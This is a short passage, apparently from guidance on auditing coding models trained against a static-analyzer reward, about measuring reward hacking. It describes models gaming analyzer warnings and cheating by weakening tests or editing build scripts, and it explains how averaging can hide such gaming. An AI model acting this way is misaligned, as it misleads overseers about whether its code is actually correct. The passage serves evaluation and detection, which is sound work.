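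overall rate = 0.9 × rate on easy warnings + 0.1 × rate on hard warnings

A model that games 20 percent of the hard warnings and none of the easy ones has an overall rate of only 2 percent.

Hacks can carry over to other coding tasks, so the audit should include tasks with no analyzer, where the model could cheat by weakening a test or editing a build script. If the trained model cheats more often than the starting model on these tasks, the analyzer reward may have taught it a more general habit of taking shortcuts.
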